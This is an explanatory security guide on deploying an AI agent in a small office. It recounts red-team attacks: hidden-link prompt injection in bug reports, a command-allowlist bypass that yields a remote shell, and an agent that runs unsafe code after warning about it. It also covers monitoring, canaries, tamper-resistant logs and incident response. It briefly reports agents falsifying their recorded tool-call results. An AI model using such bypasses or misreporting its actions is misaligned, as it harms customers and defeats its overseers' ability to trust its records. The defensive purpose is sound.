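One system used AI agents to fix bugs in GitHub projects. When a developer put a special tag on a bug report, a group of agents read the report and a copy of the code, and a judging step chose the best diagnosis. Other agents could then write the fix. The agents' terminal accepted only listed commands and refused certain dangerous options.

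Anyone who could file a bug report could attack the agent. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so a developer saw an ordinary report while the agent also read the hidden instructions. The terminal's rules banned one option of the search command `find` that runs other programs, but allowed another that does much the same. The testers used gaps like this to get a remote command line on the machine hosting the agent. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' projects.

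The second product let customers build their own agents. It included tools for running Python code and adding custom tools. When the testers asked for code that would open a remote command line, the model generated a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The custom tools had a debugging page that ran code without involving the model. The container allowed connections to any outside address and held certificates and details of internal services. Some files also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

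The GitHub agent's developers assumed that a user who tagged a report consented to everything the agent then did. They also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which didn't flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. An office could make the same mistake by setting its alerts to ignore the computer the agent runs on.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, access rules based on the user and the data, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and logs of its internal steps. Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and the testers had the first product's code, which saved them time. But *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports similar faults, which NVIDIA's own testers found during six months of assessing various agents. The four recurring faults were a lack of limits on who could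 use the agent, tools that ran any code, open outgoing connections and readable secrets. The testers found agents that ignored unauthorised users significantly harder to test, which is a good reason to keep the office's chat window closed to outsiders.

### The audit of OpenClaw

An audit examines a program's code for flaws, including ones nobody has exploited. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in the first week. AI models produce many of the findings, and OpenAI says security engineers review them before they reach a project's developers.

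That review is valuable because unfiltered reports are often wrong. OpenClaw says its developers closed 95 of 109 reports labelled "critical" as invalid. Some of these described only the agent running commands, which it is designed to do.

The audit confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own recap. None was critical, two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed every flaw that needed a repair. OpenAI backs the audit programme and also employs OpenClaw's creator. The total doesn't include any flaws the auditors missed.

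The recurring causes are more useful to an owner than the total:

- Permissions didn't always carry over when one request led to another. A colleague barred from payroll might get the file through a helper agent that never received the restriction.
- The software had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule that used one name could miss another.
- It checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as CertiK had found in March.
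- Long-running tasks kept access after someone had withdrawn it.

The last of these flaws could let a task that starts at nine still change the calendar at ten, even if the owner withdrew permission at half past nine. To prevent this, the software has to recheck the permission at every call. Step 5 of the office's test checks for this flaw.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester sends 300 different hostile emails and none succeeds. If each has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

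(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. When the number of trials n is large, the upper bound on this rate is close to 3/n.

The office agent receives 60 outside messages a day. The last column shows what the bound would allow if all 60 were attacks.

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes allowed at 60 attacks a day |
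|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 8.3 a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.8 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.6 a day, or about one every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 17 days |

Most of the office's mail is harmless. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the bound from 300 trials would allow about one successful attack every four and a half years. But sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker targeting this office could send 60 attacks a day. At that rate, it would take about 66,000 trials without a successful attack to lower the bound to one success a year.

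Even this bound applies only to emails like the ones in the test, so it is unreliable against an attacker who adapts. In the test of 12 published defences, researchers beat most of them by adapting their attacks. The GitHub agent made adapting easy because it posted detailed comments even when an attack failed, and attackers could practise on their own projects. The office agent's replies could help an attacker too, so they should never explain what the policy refused.

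A fixed rule needs fewer trials than a model because sending the same forbidden email 300 times would produce the same refusal each time. The tester learns more by testing each rule once through every tool and with every odd spelling of a file name. This still misses any route the tester doesn't think of.

A clean test result also goes out of date. Karliner advises repeating the relevant tests whenever the model, tools, connections or permissions change significantly. The office uses a remote model, so the owner should choose a fixed version if the provider offers one and otherwise rerun the hostile-email tests every month.

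### Records the agent can't alter

An agent's summary of its own work is poor evidence of what it did. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had falsified the recorded results of their tool calls. An investigator needs records from software that the agent doesn't control.

| Record | What it can show | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | What the model reported | The agent |
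| The checkpoint's log | Each proposed call, and whether the policy allowed it | Anyone who takes over the computer, unless a copy is elsewhere |
| The mail and calendar services' logs | Each action by the agent's account, often with the address it came from | The service, or someone with administrator access |
| The router's log | Which addresses the computer contacted | Whoever controls the router |

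The logs of the services that receive the agent's requests are especially useful because they also cover actions that never passed through the checkpoint. Let S be the actions that the calendar service recorded for the agent's account, and H the calls that the checkpoint allowed. The unexplained actions are:

U = everything in S that is not in H

Suppose the calendar service recorded 23 changes from the agent's account on Monday, but the checkpoint allowed only 21. Someone may have used a copied token to make the other two, or the agent may have bypassed the policy engine. The comparison works because the agent has its own account. If it shared the owner's, any change the owner made by hand would look suspicious.

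A short script should make this comparison every day, because agents take too many actions for a person to follow. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, cites the company's research on coding agents, in which about 132,000 user requests led to roughly 1.28 million commands in four weeks.

The checkpoint should immediately copy each log entry to a second machine or an online account where it can add entries but can't change or delete them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that include the actions that controls rejected. A refused attempt to open the payroll folder may be the first sign of an attack, and the services' logs won't contain it because the request never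 reached those services.

Logging has to start before anything goes wrong. The Hacker News' *The First 90 Seconds* (2026) warns that if logging starts only after someone detects a break-in, every later conclusion is weaker. People can also discover problems months later, as with the January incident that Anthropic missed in its first search. Keeping logs for a year would be sensible for the office, but they will contain clients' messages, so only the owner should be able to read the archive. The checkpoint should remove passwords and keys before it saves an entry.

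### What to watch for

According to Help Net Security, specialists at Amazon and the SANS Institute advise recording at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning alerts. An agent can do a lot of damage in that month, so the office should begin with warning signs that need no baseline.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses or sends one of the marked keys | The agent or an intruder has opened a forbidden folder | Stop the agent automatically |
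| The calendar service records a change the checkpoint didn't allow | A copied token, or a way around the policy | Stop the agent automatically |
| The log goes silent, or someone disables a security tool | A fault, or an attempt to hide something | Stop the agent automatically |
| The agent's instructions, skills or startup programs change | An attacker wants to return later | Stop the agent automatically |
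| The computer tries to contact an unknown address | Malware, or an update the owner forgot to allow | Block it and alert the owner |
| The agent makes 1,000 model requests in a day instead of about 240 | A loop, a flood of email or a stolen key | Pause the agent and alert the owner |

The figure of 240 assumes 60 messages with four model requests each. A marked key can stay in the payroll folder after the test as a permanent alarm, if the staff know about it. Security specialists call this a canary, and the agencies' guidance recommends canaries for catching agents that exceed their limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance also calls for shutdown policies that cover cases where monitors fail or someone tampers with them.

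CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a broader alert on 30 November about attackers who use AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic.

Someone running an agent on a home laptop may have no checkpoint or router log, but they can still review sent mail, recent sign-ins, connected apps and the model provider's charges once a week. This won't stop an attack in progress, but it could reveal a stolen key before the next bill arrives.

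### The order of withdrawal

Suppose the owner finds the two unexplained calendar changes. BeyondTrust's Bradley Smith argues in SC Media's *Effective incident response plans elusive for most cybersecurity teams* that responders now have to contain an attack before they investigate it. MeriTalk cites Elastic research in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. BeyondTrust and Elastic both sell security products, but containing the problem first suits the office because a false alarm would only delay a few replies.

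1. **Stop the agent's process.** The owner does this through the operating system, because a hijacked agent may ignore a chat message telling it to stop. The owner also stops its helper programs and timed jobs. This comes first because running tasks may keep withdrawn access, and the harness could request new tokens.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** The owner signs in to each service from another computer and cancels the refresh token along with any access tokens. This locks out a thief who has copied them.
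3. **Cut the network.** The owner unplugs the cable and turns off the wireless connection, which stops any remaining malware from sending data or reaching the other office computers.
4. **Replace every secret within reach.** The owner issues new passwords and keys and cancels the old ones.
5. **Rebuild the agent's memory and skills.** The owner reinstalls them from clean copies, since an attacker may have left instructions for later sessions.

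The first three steps should take a few minutes. If the process doesn't stop within seconds, the owner should unplug the cable. Larger organisations can automate the response. Under the guidance in Help Net Security, they revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, disable tools and restrict data all at once.

The owner can use the reach calculation to find the secrets that need replacing. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, written for US agencies after attackers broke into widely used network software, describes a similar method for identifying the systems accessed with each credential that may have leaked. If the office's sandbox held, only the credentials for the mailbox, calendar and model service need replacing. If it failed, or the owner can't tell, the list includes every secret on the computer and everything those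 secrets open. In the office's original setup, that would have included the bank and the backup server.

Only the service that issued a key can cancel it. According to Lebanon 24, the coding service OpenCode told some customers in 2026 that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had leaked. Some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Deleting those keys from OpenCode would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it.

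The owner should copy the disk before rebuilding anything, to keep evidence of what happened. CISA did something similar when its cloud keys turned up in a public code repository in May. The agency removed the repository from public view, kept a copy for investigators, took its development systems offline and reset the credentials (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*).

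If malware may have run outside the sandbox, the owner has to reinstall the operating system as well. The owner should keep the agent's old notes off the new installation unless someone has read each one, and should add the new keys only after the rebuild. The agencies' guidance recommends checking that monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown all work before a restart. It also suggests replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The office can add the email that caused the incident to its test messages.

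Untested plans often fail, and Heath Renfrow of the security firm Fenix24 calls an untested plan "little more than documentation". The owner should practise the first three steps with a colleague twice a year and time them. The colleague needs to be able to do them alone, because the owner may be unreachable when the alert arrives.

### Incidents that affect other people

The agencies published their guidance on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting.

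The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The office agent's use of a stray key after a failed login could be a control incident, but not if the agent was following a hidden order in an email, because the guidance treats prompt injection as an instruction.

The distinction helps an investigator decide what to fix, but the owner may not know the cause when an alert arrives. According to Lebanon 24, BeyondTrust's specialist makes the same objection and says investigators should first ask whose credentials were used. The office should follow the same steps to withdraw access in either case.

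In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security company's co-founder, criticises the guidance for neglecting outside victims and the identity logs that would show how an agent got in. According to National Law Review, the guidance does tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But a victim that misses the intrusion, as two did in Anthropic's cases, depends on the operator to detect and report it.

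Parnes makes a stronger case for identity logs. An operator's transcript can show what its agent tried, but the victim needs its own record of which account signed in, with which token and from where. The office could be the victim of someone else's agent, so it should turn on sign-in logs for all its online accounts, including those its own agent never uses.

If the office's agent causes harm, the owner should tell the affected clients what it changed or sent, when, and what they need to do. The owner can find the first two in the services' logs. The owner should also check whether the law requires a report to a regulator, since there may be a deadline for reporting leaked client data.
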